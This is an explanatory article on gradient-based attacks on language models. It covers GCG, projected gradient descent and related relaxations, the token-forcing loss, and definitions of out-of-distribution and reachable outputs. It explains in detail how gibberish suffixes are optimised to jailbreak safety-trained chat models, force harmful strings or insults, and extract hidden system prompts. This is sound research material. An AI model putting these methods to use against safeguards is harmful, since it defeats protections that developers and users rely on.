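# Gradient-based attacks that force language models to produce out-of-distribution outputs

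## How a prompt is optimised to force a chosen output

A gradient-based attack on a language model searches for a prompt that makes the model write a string the attacker has chosen. The attacker needs a copy of the model to measure how likely the string is after the current prompt, and uses the model's derivatives to estimate which parts of the prompt to change. After a few hundred rounds, the search often finds a prompt that looks like gibberish but still makes the model write the string. Researchers developed these attacks mostly to get past safety training, so the target is usually text that the model can write but has been trained not to. It is less clear whether the same search can force text unlike anything in the model's training data, such as a run of random tokens.

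### Tokens, probabilities and training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces of text (a common word, part of a rarer one, a punctuation mark) from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary's size, V, is usually in the tens of thousands. Given any sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

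The results of an attack depend on how the program picks each token. Under greedy decoding it always takes the most probable token, so each prompt has exactly one output. Under sampling it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can give a different output each time. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is, and a temperature of zero is equivalent to greedy decoding. Papers on attacks use different methods, so their success rates are not always comparable. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, set the temperature to zero when they tested ChatGPT and Claude, but for Google's PaLM-2 they sampled eight completions and counted a success if any of them showed the behaviour they wanted. Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost)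 Anything*, sampled 50 completions per prompt and averaged how much of the target appeared in them.

Surprisal, the negative logarithm of a probability, measures how unlikely an output is. With natural logarithms, a token of probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69, one of probability 0.01 has 4.6, and one of 65,000 equally likely tokens has 11.1. Surprisal is convenient because a string's surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals, whereas its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it.

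In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that define it, so that the model assigns high probability to a huge body of text. Post-training adjusts the weights further so that the model follows instructions and refuses some requests. This makes certain strings very unlikely but not impossible, because the formula that turns the model's raw scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero. For example, Geiping and colleagues note that the fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta chat model that many attack papers test, leads it to open replies with either agreement or a refusal, and that a harmless opening made of digits becomes unlikely as a side effect.

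White-box access means that the attacker has the model's weights. An attacker without them can query the model but can't compute the gradients that all the methods below need. In practice, the methods therefore run only on models whose weights are public, although a prompt found on one model sometimes works on another.

### The token-forcing loss

An attack prompt has fixed and free parts. Some text comes first (a system prompt, perhaps a question), then L attack tokens that the attacker may choose, then a little more fixed text such as the markers that open the model's turn. After all this comes the target string, T tokens long. Write x for the attack tokens, c(x) for the complete prompt that contains them, and t₁ to t_T for the target. The quantity to minimise is

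$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p\left(t_i \mid c(x),\, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}\right)$$

which is just the surprisal of each target token, added up. *Claudini* (2026), a project in which AI agents designed new attack algorithms, uses the name token-forcing loss for it. Zou and colleagues minimise the same thing.

To compute all T terms, the attacker appends the whole target to the prompt, runs the model once, and reads off the probability of each target token given the prompt and the target tokens before it. The result is a smooth function of the model's inputs, so it has a gradient. But the fifth term, for example, measures only how likely t₅ is once t₁ to t₄ are in place, regardless of whether the model would have written them.

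This is why a low loss does not guarantee that the model produces the string by itself. Suppose a target has 16 tokens, and after some prompt 15 of them have probability 0.99 while the remaining one has 0.30, with a rival token at 0.60. The loss is only about 1.4, but greedy decoding never produces the string because it picks the rival and then continues from a different text. If all 16 target tokens instead have probability 0.55 after a second prompt, the loss is about 9.6, seven times as high. Greedy decoding then produces the string every time, because no other token can be more probable at any position.

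Under sampling, the order of the two prompts reverses. In *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) use the fact that the probability of sampling the exact target is e raised to minus the loss. The first prompt therefore has about a one in four chance of producing the target, and the second about seven in 100,000. A total loss below 0.69 also guarantees the target under greedy decoding, because every target token then has a probability above one half and must be the most probable.

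In real attacks, a low average loss does not guarantee that the model produces the target string. Zou and colleagues tried to force 100 harmful strings out of two chat models, using a collection whose strings average 16 tokens, and counted only exact matches as successes. On Vicuna-7B, their method reduced the average loss to 0.1 and forced 88 strings, while an older method, AutoPrompt, reduced it to 0.5 and forced 25. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, their method reached a loss of 0.3 and forced 57 strings, while AutoPrompt reached 0.9 and forced 3. If these losses are averages per token, as such figures usually are, a loss of 0.3 adds up to 4.8 over 16 tokens, which gives the whole string a probability below one percent.

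Most jailbreak papers use only a short affirmative opening as the target string and rely on the model to continue with the rest of the answer, so their success rates measure something much looser than forcing a string. Another complication is that the attack manipulates token numbers, whereas a user types text. Some token sequences, once written out as text, are tokenised differently, and the attack then fails for a reason that the loss doesn't measure. Geiping and colleagues follow Zou and colleagues in using tokens made of plain ASCII characters, which makes this failure rarer.

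### Greedy Coordinate Gradient, step by step

With 20 attack tokens and a vocabulary of 65,000, there are roughly 10⁹⁶ possible prompts. Changing a single token gives 1.3 million options, and testing each one requires a separate run of the model. Zou and colleagues' Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) method uses the gradient to narrow these options to a number that is practical to test.

Tokens are discrete, but an attack can take a gradient with respect to a token by writing it as a one-hot vector. This vector has V numbers, where V is the vocabulary size, and all of them are 0 except for a 1 at the token's position in the vocabulary. The model multiplies the vector by a table to get the token's embedding, the list of numbers it computes with. Every step from the vector to the loss is differentiable, so the gradient measures how the loss would respond if the 0 at another token's position rose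 slightly, even though no valid input contains such a value.

Each step of GCG begins with one forward pass (running the model to get the loss) and one backward pass (working back through it to get the derivatives). This gives V derivatives at each of the L positions, one for every possible replacement token. At each position, GCG shortlists the k tokens with the most negative derivatives, which are estimated to reduce the loss most. It then builds a batch of B candidate prompts, each a copy of the current prompt with the token at one random position replaced by a random token from that position's shortlist. GCG runs the model on all B candidates to compute their true losses and keeps the candidate with the lowest loss as the new prompt.

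Zou and colleagues used L = 20, k = 256 and B = 512 for 500 steps. With these settings, the shortlists hold 5,120 swaps and each step tests a tenth of them, so a full run takes about 256,000 forward passes. Testing the swaps uses nearly all of the compute. Computing the gradient takes much less, but it only estimates the effect of each swap.

An invented example shows how the guess goes wrong. The vocabulary has four tokens, A to D, and the attack and the target are one token each. Each embedding is a single number z, and the loss is 1 + (z − 1)². The current attack token is A, at z = 0, where the loss is 2 and its slope is −2. The derivative for each token is this slope times the token's embedding, and the predicted loss after a swap is the current loss plus the new token's derivative minus A's.

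| Token | Embedding z | Derivative | Predicted loss after swap | True loss after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (current) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 3 | −6 | −4 | 5 |
| D | −1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Swapping in C would cut the target's probability from about 14 percent to under 1 percent, which ties it for the worst swap, yet the gradient ranks it best by a wide margin. The loss slopes downward from A towards C, but C is so far away that the curve has passed its lowest point and risen again. (The predicted loss of −4 is a warning sign, because surprisal can't be negative.) With a shortlist of two, GCG tests C and B, finds losses of 5 and 1, and moves to B. With a shortlist of one, it tests only C and moves there, because the published algorithm takes the best candidate in the batch without comparing it to the current prompt.

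The forward passes correct a wrong order within the shortlist, but they can't recover a good token that was left off it. The derivative is accurate only for tiny changes, whereas a swap jumps from one embedding to another, and a real model's loss has a more complicated shape than a parabola. Attacks therefore use large shortlists and large batches.

GCG combined techniques that were already several years old. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) changed single characters to attack classifiers that sort news stories by topic. It used the gradient with respect to one-hot characters to estimate how each flip would change the loss, then picked the flip with the best estimate. This needs one forward and one backward pass, whereas an exact search needs a forward pass for every possible flip. To make several flips, it recomputed the gradient after each one. HotFlip raised the loss on the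 correct answer, whereas GCG lowers it on a chosen one, but the arithmetic is the same with the sign reversed. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) was designed to find prompts that bring out what a model knows, not to attack it. It built on a search that Wallace and colleagues published in 2019, in which the gradient supplies a shortlist and a forward pass checks each entry. AutoPrompt chooses one position before testing replacements there, while GCG draws candidates from all positions at once. Zou and colleagues describe this change as seemingly minor, but with the same batch size it increased the number of target strings Vicuna produced from 25 to 88. Many variants followed. *Claudini* collects 33 earlier methods, of which 21 search over discrete tokens and four use no gradients.

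### Relaxing tokens into mixtures

The other eight give up discrete tokens for part of the search. Instead of a one-hot vector, each position holds V weights that are non-negative and sum to one, for example 70 percent of one token and 30 percent of another. The embedding is then the weighted average of the tokens' embeddings. Nobody could type such a mixture, but the model can compute with it, and the loss changes smoothly as the weights change. Ordinary gradient descent applies, and it can adjust all L positions in one step, whereas GCG changes a single token. (A soft prompt goes further and optimises the embeddings directly, with no tie to any token.)

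The difficulty comes at the end, when the mixtures have to be turned back into single tokens. In the invented example, a mixture of two thirds A and one third C averages out at z = 1, where the loss is 1, the lowest possible. Rounding to the heaviest token gives A, with a loss of 2, which is where the search started. Half C and half D also average 1, but rounding to either token gives a loss of 5. The relaxed search can therefore reach the lowest possible loss without giving the attacker a usable prompt. Most of the work on this family of methods tries to prevent that.

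Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, search for a distribution over prompts instead of a single prompt. Their method, GBDA, keeps a matrix Θ with one score for each position and each token. To get weights for position i, it adds random noise g to the scores, divides by a temperature τ, and normalises:

$$\pi_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left((\Theta_{ij} + g_{ij})/\tau\right)}{\sum_{v=1}^{V} \exp\left((\Theta_{iv} + g_{iv})/\tau\right)}$$

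Because the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, the weights behave like random draws of single tokens as τ approaches zero. So at low temperature each sample is close to a real prompt, and the formula still has a gradient. Geisler and colleagues point out that although each sample may be nearly one-hot, nothing pushes the distribution itself to settle on one token, so the prompt that the attacker finally draws may differ from the ones that scored well.

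PEZ, introduced by Wen, Jain and colleagues in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023), keeps a continuous prompt and rounds each of its vectors to the nearest token embedding at every step. It computes the gradient at the rounded prompt but applies the update to the continuous one (*Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, 2024). The model therefore processes only real tokens, while small updates can accumulate in the continuous prompt until a vector rounds to a different token.

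In the exact-string test run by Zou and colleagues, GBDA and PEZ forced none of the 100 strings on either model, with average losses from 2.3 to 5.0. For a while, this suggested that the whole family of methods could not force exact strings.

Geisler and colleagues revisited the question in 2024 with projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack on image classifiers. They optimise the token weights directly and correct them after every gradient step. The first correction makes the weights non-negative and sum to one again by shifting them all by the same amount and setting any that fall below zero to zero, which removes most tokens from the mixture. The second pushes the remaining weights away from an even blend and towards a single token. The method then takes the heaviest token at each position, computes the true loss of that discrete prompt, and keeps the best prompt found so far.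 In a run on Falcon-7B-Instruct, the corrections narrowed about 65,000 possible tokens per position to around 10.

On Vicuna, PGD ran 28.2 iterations per second and GCG ran 0.3. This ratio overstates PGD's advantage, because each GCG iteration tested 256 candidates and the PGD figure comes from attacking 25 prompts in parallel. After 60 seconds of computing per prompt, PGD had succeeded on 87 percent of jailbreak attempts, GCG on 83 percent and GBDA on 40 percent. Success was judged by matching phrases in the reply, not by whether the model produced an exact string. Adding the second correction lowered PGD's average loss from 0.085 to 0.078, but each figure has a standard error of about 0.01, so the correction's contribution is unclear. Geisler and colleagues attribute most of the gain over GBDA to the choice of relaxation, and they report that PGD can go many iterations without finding a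 better discrete prompt.

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, tie the rounding to the progress of the attack. They found that the relaxed search usually ends in dense mixtures, far from any single token, and that rounding these makes the loss jump. Their method (ADC) therefore limits how many tokens a mixture may contain, and tightens the limit as the attack improves. After each step it keeps only the S largest weights at each position, where S is e raised to the number of target tokens that the model still gets wrong. With ten wrong, S is about 22,000, hardly a restriction. With one wrong it is 2.7, and with none it is 1, a real token. (Elsewhere Hu and colleagues put the loss in place of the count, which allows values such as 1.2; the method then lets a fifth of the positions mix two tokens and holds the rest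 to one.)

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a well-defended model, ADC jailbroke 96.2 percent of the test requests with its schedule, but 29.0, 62.3 and 0.0 percent with S fixed at 1, 2 and 3. Without momentum, which carries over part of each previous step, the success rate fell to 4 percent.

Hu and colleagues also avoid the exponential formula that GBDA uses to keep its weights valid, because it makes the gradient for a token's score proportional to the token's current weight. A token whose weight has dropped to almost zero therefore gets almost no gradient and can hardly return, even if it has become useful. ADC adjusts the weights directly, so a discarded token can come back at the next step.

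Each step of a relaxation takes little compute, updates every position at once, and can pass through mixtures of tokens on the way from one prompt to another. GCG needs hundreds of forward passes to change one token, but it computes every loss on a prompt made of actual tokens. This difference matters most near the end, when perhaps one or two target tokens are still wrong and only an exact swap will fix them. ADC slows down at this point, which Hu and colleagues attribute to its large fixed step size. They therefore run ADC from eight starting points and, if none succeeds, pass the best prompt to GCG for 100 steps.

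On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG alone forced the exact output for 41.3 percent of 574 harmful strings, ADC alone for 32.6 percent, and the two in sequence for 75.4 percent, with two thirds of GCG's maximum compute. GCG's 41.3 percent is well below the 57 percent that Zou and colleagues measured on the same model, though they used only the first 100 strings. On Vicuna, GCG alone forced 90.6 percent of the strings and the combination forced all of them. These targets are all fluent English sentences, so high scores on them are weak evidence of how well either family of attacks works on targets with no structure.

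## What makes an output out-of-distribution

Calling an output out-of-distribution means little without specifying the model and the contexts, because the same string can be improbable after one prompt and likely after another. A string can also be likely under a pretrained model but improbable under the chat model built from it.

Low probability alone does not make a string out-of-distribution either, because every long string is improbable. If a model gives each token of a 16-token English sentence a probability of 0.2, the sentence has a surprisal of 26 and a probability of about one in 150 billion, yet it is not odd. A useful test compares a string's surprisal with that of ordinary text of the same length, such as the model's own samples in a suitable context. The table below uses "ordinary" and "high" in this relative sense, and "natural" for the kind of text people write and publish.

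### Four senses and a test for each

| Kind of output | Whose surprisal | In which contexts | Result that puts a string in this class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of place | The attacked model's | The prompt at hand, then natural text | High here, ordinary in at least one natural context |
| Suppressed | The pretrained and the post-trained model's | The same conversation for both | Ordinary for the pretrained model, high for the post-trained one |
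| Unnatural | The pretrained model's | Natural text that does not already contain the string | High in every context |
| Beyond the model's ability | The attacked model's | Prompts that state the task without the answer | High for all correct answers taken together |

A line from a recipe is out of place in an answer about tax law. If the line has ordinary surprisal after even one cookbook page, it is only out of place, not improbable in every context.

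The relevant measure for a suppressed output is how much post-training raised its surprisal. If an opening word has a probability of 0.1 under the pretrained model and one in a million after post-training, its surprisal has risen by 11.5 nats. A single random token has a surprisal of about the same size, so the two cases can look alike over one token. Over a whole string, if post-training pushes down only the opening, the rest of a suppressed answer has ordinary surprisal once the opening is in place, whereas a random-token target adds about 11 nats at every position. A pretrained model may never have seen the markers that divide a chat into turns, so a plain-text transcript of the conversation is a fairer context for measuring its surprisal.

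Random-token targets are the clearest case of unnatural output, and they need no measurement. Take any context c that someone chose without knowing the target. The average surprisal of a token drawn uniformly from the vocabulary then satisfies

$$\frac{1}{V}\sum_{t=1}^{V} -\log p(t \mid c) \;\geq\; \log V$$

with equality only when the model spreads its probability evenly. A model that favours some tokens gains on those and loses more on the rest. With a vocabulary of 65,000, the average is at least 11.1 per token, or 177 for 16 tokens, against 26 for the English sentence above. The inequality fails if the person choosing the context knows the target, which is how copying gets around it.

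For other strings, nobody can check every natural context, so calling one "unnatural" is a presumption that a single counterexample would overturn. Memorised text supplies such counterexamples. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered 128-bit identifiers from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, although each occurred in only one training document. Such an identifier looks random, but the model gives it a high probability after the right few words. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports extracting more than 10,000 memorised passages from ChatGPT with $200 worth of queries, including web addresses and similar identifiers.

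The surprisal of one string can't test whether a model is able to do a task, because most tasks have many correct answers. The relevant measure is their total probability, which in practice is estimated by sampling replies and checking them. If one reply in a thousand is correct, the surprisal of getting a correct answer is only 6.9 nats, even if each individual correct answer is extremely unlikely. Geiping and colleagues assume this kind of boundary between what a model can and can't do when they ask whether users can coerce it into anything "it is technically capable of".

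### Hard cases

Geiping and colleagues chose a sequence of random numbers in advance and optimized 256 attack tokens to make Llama-2-7B-Chat output it. The attack raised the sequence's probability from about 0 percent to about 100 percent, and the 70-billion-parameter version behaved similarly. They acknowledge that the attack may work only because the numbers are harmless and lie outside the domain of both pretraining and safety training. It is doubtful that they lie outside pretraining, since the web is full of digits. In the middle of a table of figures, a model that spreads its probability evenly over the ten digits gives each a surprisal of about 2.3 nats, the natural logarithm of ten. That is far below the surprisal of a token drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. The sequence is therefore not unnatural text, though it is out of place in a chat and fine-tuning may have suppressed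 it as a side effect.

Profanity is a clear example of suppression. Insults are common online, but Meta trained its Llama chat models to answer hostile messages politely. In the examples that Geiping and colleagues list, attacks of 8 or 16 tokens made a range of chat models output one particular insult, with success rates from 33 to 100 percent.

A web address absent from the model's training data is harder to classify. Geiping and colleagues forced one that they describe as completely novel to the model. The beginning of an address is predictable, but the identifier at the end may not be. If it has 11 characters, each drawn at random from 64 symbols, it adds about 46 nats to the surprisal in any context that doesn't reveal it. The same is true of every new address of that form, and people publish new ones all the time, so the string is typical of its kind. By the table's relative standard,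 it is therefore only out of place. Those 46 nats still make the attack harder, because the model has neither memorized the characters nor learned a rule that predicts them, so the prompt has to determine them.

An output's strangeness is measured by how much its surprisal exceeds that of ordinary text, while its difficulty for the attacker depends on its total surprisal, which measures how much the prompt has to specify. Random tokens are extreme on both measures.

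A correct proof that nobody has written may not have unusually high surprisal, since it consists of fluent mathematical prose, and a wrong proof of the same theorem could have lower surprisal. The new proof may also be within the model's ability, since a model may be able to prove things that nobody has yet asked it to prove. A gradient-based attack can't show whether it is, because the attacker must already have the proof to use as the target. A successful attack shows only that the model can be made to reproduce that proof. To test the model's ability, one would give it the theorem alone and check whether any of its replies is a valid proof.

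### Strange prompts and ordinary outputs

The prompts that gradient-based attacks find are usually far stranger than the text they produce. *Between the Bars* (2024) found that gradient-based jailbreaks are highly out-of-distribution for the model, even compared with prompts of very similar meaning. Clustering without labels separated the two groups. The harmful text that these jailbreaks induce is ordinary prose, and the jailbreaks resemble it in meaning. The paper therefore describes them as "bugs" that induce "features", meaning abnormal inputs that cause understandable changes in the model. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, hypothesise instead that adversarial suffixes may themselves be features, strong enough to dominate a model's behaviour. The two papers disagree about the input, and both views are compatible with an ordinary output.

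In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) searched for strange prompts that would produce ordinary outputs. They gave Vicuna an ordinary request, such as one to describe how stars form, and sampled 100 replies, so the target texts were ordinary too. Then they used GCG to search for a different prompt that made those same replies as likely as possible. The prompts they found were mostly gibberish, but they made the replies more likely than sensible paraphrases did. For the request about stars, the replies' surprisal was on average 4.4 higher under the gibberish prompt than under the original, and 16.3 higher under a paraphrase that GPT-4 had reconstructed from the replies. When the search started from GPT-4's paraphrase, it found a prompt that made the replies more likely than the paraphrase did for about 92 percent of 100 requests.

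*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) found that optimised prompts rely on tokens that are rare in the training data. A simple classifier that reads a few of the model's internal activations could also tell them from natural prompts with high accuracy, although both kinds of prompt led to similar outputs. These results are not evidence that attacks can force strange outputs, because the target outputs in the experiments were not strange.

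A simple prompt can also lead to an out-of-place output. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, the prompt asked ChatGPT to repeat a word forever. ChatGPT often stopped after fewer than 200 copies and could then produce memorised training text, which was out of place but not new to the model.

### The reachable output set

A string's surprisal under natural prompts does not settle whether some other prompt could produce it. For that one needs the reachable output set, which contains every output that at least one permitted prompt makes the model produce. With at most L attack tokens allowed and greedy decoding, it is

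$$R_L = \{\, y : \text{for some } x \text{ of at most } L \text{ tokens, the model writes } y \text{ after } c(x) \,\}$$

Under ordinary sampling, the set would contain every string, because no string has a probability of exactly zero. A definition can avoid this by assuming greedy decoding, as here, or by requiring a minimum probability.

In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) take the second approach and also restrict which outputs their theory covers. They call a sentence meaningful if it can be assembled from segments of text found on the internet, whether or not the result is true or sensible. They call a model well-trained if every sentence it produces with probability at or above some threshold is meaningful, and controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting input leads to that sentence almost surely.

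They leave out gibberish because there is so much of it. A vocabulary of ten thousand tokens and a context of a thousand tokens allow 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ sequences, while they estimate that the internet contains about 10¹⁰ tokens. Almost every possible sequence is noise, and a well-trained model gives noise almost no probability. They postulate that such a model can map arbitrary sentences onto arbitrary sentences, including gibberish, but note that this can't be tested exhaustively. Their definition of controllability does not cover gibberish outputs.

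The definition of "meaningful" is also imprecise. Soatto and colleagues leave the length of a segment open, excluding only single tokens because allowing them would make every sequence meaningful. If segments can be two or three tokens long, a lot of near-gibberish counts as meaningful. A random identifier also counts if someone once posted it, but may not otherwise.

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, reject the restriction because it removes out-of-distribution inputs and outputs from the theory and makes the results hard to apply to real systems. In their definition, inputs and outputs may be any token sequences, and a model is controllable only if every sequence is reachable from every starting text. A single unreachable sequence would make a model uncontrollable, so their experiments use a less strict measure, the share of targets in a dataset that no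 prompt of at most k tokens can produce. A search can only put an upper limit on this share, because a failed search does not prove that no prompt exists. Their experiments use only one-token targets.

The wider definition, which admits every string, suits gradient-based attacks better. Restricting outputs to meaningful sentences describes fairly well what a model writes after normal prompts, but GCG feeds the model gibberish, and Soatto and colleagues acknowledge that the reachable set is then unpredictable. A theory that excludes random tokens by definition can't be used to determine whether an attack can force a model to produce them. However, admitting every string also creates a problem, because a chat model will repeat almost anything if asked.

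### Copying

Bhargava and colleagues exclude one trivial solution, in which the user writes the target into the text and the model generates nothing. They don't exclude another, in which the user includes the target in a prompt and asks the model to repeat it. If this counts as forcing an out-of-distribution output, no attack algorithm is needed.

1. The target is a string of random tokens, so its surprisal is very high in contexts chosen without knowledge of it.
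2. Training taught the model to copy. Documents quote and repeat themselves, and post-training rewards a model for doing what the user asks.
3. After a prompt that contains the string and asks for it back, each of its tokens is therefore very probable. At 0.99 per token, 16 tokens have a total surprisal of 0.16.
4. A language model's distribution is always conditional on a context.
5. So after this prompt the string is in distribution, and the prompt has forced nothing unusual.

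The premises hold for any model that copies reliably, but the conclusion is too broad. Every successful attack finds a prompt that makes the model write the target. If that makes an output in-distribution, then no forced output can be out-of-distribution, however strange the string or the prompt. Judging the string without its prompt has the opposite problem, because every random string then counts as out-of-distribution and "please repeat this" is a successful attack for nearly all of them.

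It helps to add up the surprisal of the prompt and the output together:

$$-\log p(\text{prompt}, \text{output}) = -\log p(\text{prompt}) - \log p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt})$$

In the copying case, the random string has a surprisal of about 177 or more where it first appears, in the prompt, and 0.16 where the model repeats it. The improbable text is now the prompt rather than the output given that prompt. The output is still unnatural by the test in the table, which excludes contexts that already contain the string, but it is evidence only that the model can copy, which we already knew.

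A gibberish prompt and a prompt that asks the model to copy a string both contain information about the target string, but copying is general. Replacing the string in the copying prompt with another changes the output to match. A prompt that GCG finds for one random string has no obvious part to replace.

Geiping and colleagues optimised a single string of gibberish to make Llama-2-7B-Chat reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer puts before a conversation. They optimised the string over many system prompts, and one version succeeded 90 percent of the time on prompts not used in the search. The string can't have contained the text of those prompts, so it worked by making the model copy text from elsewhere in the context.

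Researchers studying memorisation faced the same problem earlier. Carlini and colleagues define a string as extractable if some prefix makes it the model's most likely continuation, which is close to the definition of a reachable output. They acknowledge in a footnote that this would make every string extractable, because a prefix can ask the model to repeat the string. Banning prefixes that contain the exact string doesn't help, they add, because a prefix can ask the model to put a sentence into lower case. They therefore consider only short prefixes.

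*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) measures memorisation by dividing the length of a text by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it exactly. A ratio above one counts as memorisation. A prompt that contains the whole text can't score above one, so copying the text from the prompt doesn't count. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, notes that the search for this prompt uses GCG and compares the measure to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string.

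A limit on prompt length still allows some easy targets. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) puts strings that repeat a few tokens or count upwards in a separate category, because a model can continue them from the pattern alone. A short prompt can elicit a very long string of this kind. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* considers raising the threshold to the ratio that an ordinary compression program achieves on the same text, so that a prompt has to achieve a higher ratio than the program.

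A limit on prompt length is too strict when the target is random tokens. There are far fewer short prompts than long strings, so if the prompt must be much shorter than the target, nearly all random targets have no prompt that produces them. It is better to restrict overlap, allowing a prompt of any length as long as it does not contain the target's tokens. This restriction has to cover the fixed text as well as the attack tokens, because otherwise the system-prompt attack would satisfy it.

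Limiting overlap between the prompt and the target is harder than limiting the prompt's length. Many of the prompts that Geiping and colleagues found contain the target's own words in different case, misspelt or broken into pieces, even though the loss depends only on the output. In one experiment on random-token targets, covered below, an AI agent also turned to copying. Restricting which characters the prompt can use prevents literal copying. Geiping and colleagues forced the model to output a web address using attack tokens made only of Chinese characters, so the tokens couldn't spell out the address. However, they allowed 256 such tokens, which is enough for a less direct encoding. A ban on shared tokens would also miss a cipher, or a string written backwards in different tokens. Replacing part of the prompt and checking whether the output changes to match would expose such encodings,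 provided that the experimenter can guess the rule.

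## Targeted attacks on outputs the model already produces

Most jailbreaks specify only the opening of a compliant reply and leave the rest to the model. This can work because safety training, as Zou and colleagues describe it, is a repair applied to models that can already produce harmful content.

### An opening or a whole string

The target in these attacks is typically a sentence that agrees to help and restates the request. Zou and colleagues considered using one complete harmful answer instead, but saw two drawbacks. Most requests have many acceptable answers, and the model may assign others a higher probability than the one the attacker wrote. A prompt tuned to one answer also works for only one request, whereas they wanted a suffix that works for many. If the target were a single agreeing word, a suffix could produce it by cancelling the request and asking for a joke. Restating the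 request in the target makes this less likely.

The restatement makes the target longer but not much harder, because the request is already in the prompt and the model can copy from it. Suppose that post-training has lowered the probability of the first agreeing word to one in a million, and that each of the nine tokens after it has a probability of 0.7 once that word is in place. The target's surprisal is then about 17 nats, of which the first token accounts for 13.8, so the attack mainly has to make that one token more likely. By contrast, the 26 nats of the 16-token English sentence considered earlier are spread evenly over its positions, so the attack has to raise the probability of every token.

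Zou and colleagues tested both tasks. For the exact strings, the attack tokens made up the entire user message, so there was no request to copy from. For the behaviours, the attack tokens followed a harmful request, and any reasonable attempt to carry out the request counted as a success. The table compares the exact-string rates given earlier with those for behaviours, as percentages of 100 targets.

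| Model | Task | GCG | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Behaviour | 99 | 95 |
| Vicuna-7B | Exact string | 88 | 25 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Behaviour | 56 | 45 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Exact string | 57 | 3 |

Results from AutoPrompt, a weaker search than GCG, show how much harder it is to force an exact string than to get a model to comply with a request. AutoPrompt got Vicuna to comply nearly as often as GCG did, but forced fewer than a third as many strings. On Llama-2, GCG's success rates for the two tasks were almost equal, which seems to contradict this. However, a behaviour attack can fail in a way that a string attack can't, because the model may write the agreeable opening and then give no real help.

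The 56 percent also understates how often suffixes can work on Llama-2. When Zou and colleagues optimised a single suffix over 25 requests, it worked on 88 percent of those requests and on 84 percent of 100 others. Many of the failures with one suffix per request therefore probably occurred because the search missed a suffix that would have worked.

A method that is good at jailbreaking can still be almost useless for forcing exact strings. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic et al., 2024) tested AutoDAN, a gradient-free attack that evolves fluent jailbreak prompts, on this task. On Vicuna-7B, AutoDAN forced one of 574 strings in one mode and none in the other, although its prompts were about 70 tokens long. Limited compute may explain part of this result, because AutoDAN's default settings allowed only about a quarter as many queries as the paper's own attack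 used.

### Matching the opening more often

In *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) tried to make the gradient better at predicting which token swaps help. Each block of a language model computes an update and adds it to the block's input, which a "skip connection" carries forward unchanged. The gradient flows back along both paths. In attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat, they found that the two paths' contributions to the gradient pointed in partly opposite directions in most blocks. Halving the contribution from the update path raised the share of prompts that produced the exact target from 54 to 72 percent. Weakening the skip path instead reduced the share to zero.

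Their second change replaced the gradient at one position in a middle layer with a direction based on how far the search had already moved the model's internal activations. This change alone gave 70 percent, and the two changes together gave 87 percent, 33 points above their GCG baseline.

That baseline was a reduced version of GCG that tested 20 candidates per step. Standard GCG, which tests 512, matched 60 percent of the targets, 27 points below Li and colleagues' combined method, and took 85 minutes per prompt compared with 3 for theirs. The difference in match rate varied between models. The combined method matched 62 percent on Llama-2-13B-Chat and 94 percent on Mistral-7B-Instruct, compared with 58 and 95 percent for standard GCG.

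The 87 percent that Li and colleagues reported is for exact matches of affirmative openings to 100 harmful requests, with each request included in the prompt. The 57 percent that Zou and colleagues reported on the same model is for exact matches of whole harmful sentences, so the two figures are not comparable. An automated judge rated only 68 percent of the replies in Li and colleagues' test as successful jailbreaks, so in at least 19 percent of cases the model wrote the opening word for word but did not go on to give a harmful answer.

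A fixed opening can also be a poor target because a model may comply in different words, which the loss counts as failure. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, instead sample the model's responses during the search, have a judge score them for harmfulness, and favour prompts that make the harmful ones more likely. This roughly doubled GCG's success rate on Llama 3 8B, which suggests that attacks using a fixed opening can overstate a model's robustness.

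Sampling responses and judging them helps little when the target is a string of random tokens. Sampling is useful only if some responses come closer to the goal than others, and a judge that accepts only one exact string would reject every sample until the attack had almost succeeded. Because no other wording counts as success, the token-forcing loss suits exact-string attacks better than it suits jailbreaking.

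### Insults and forbidden promises

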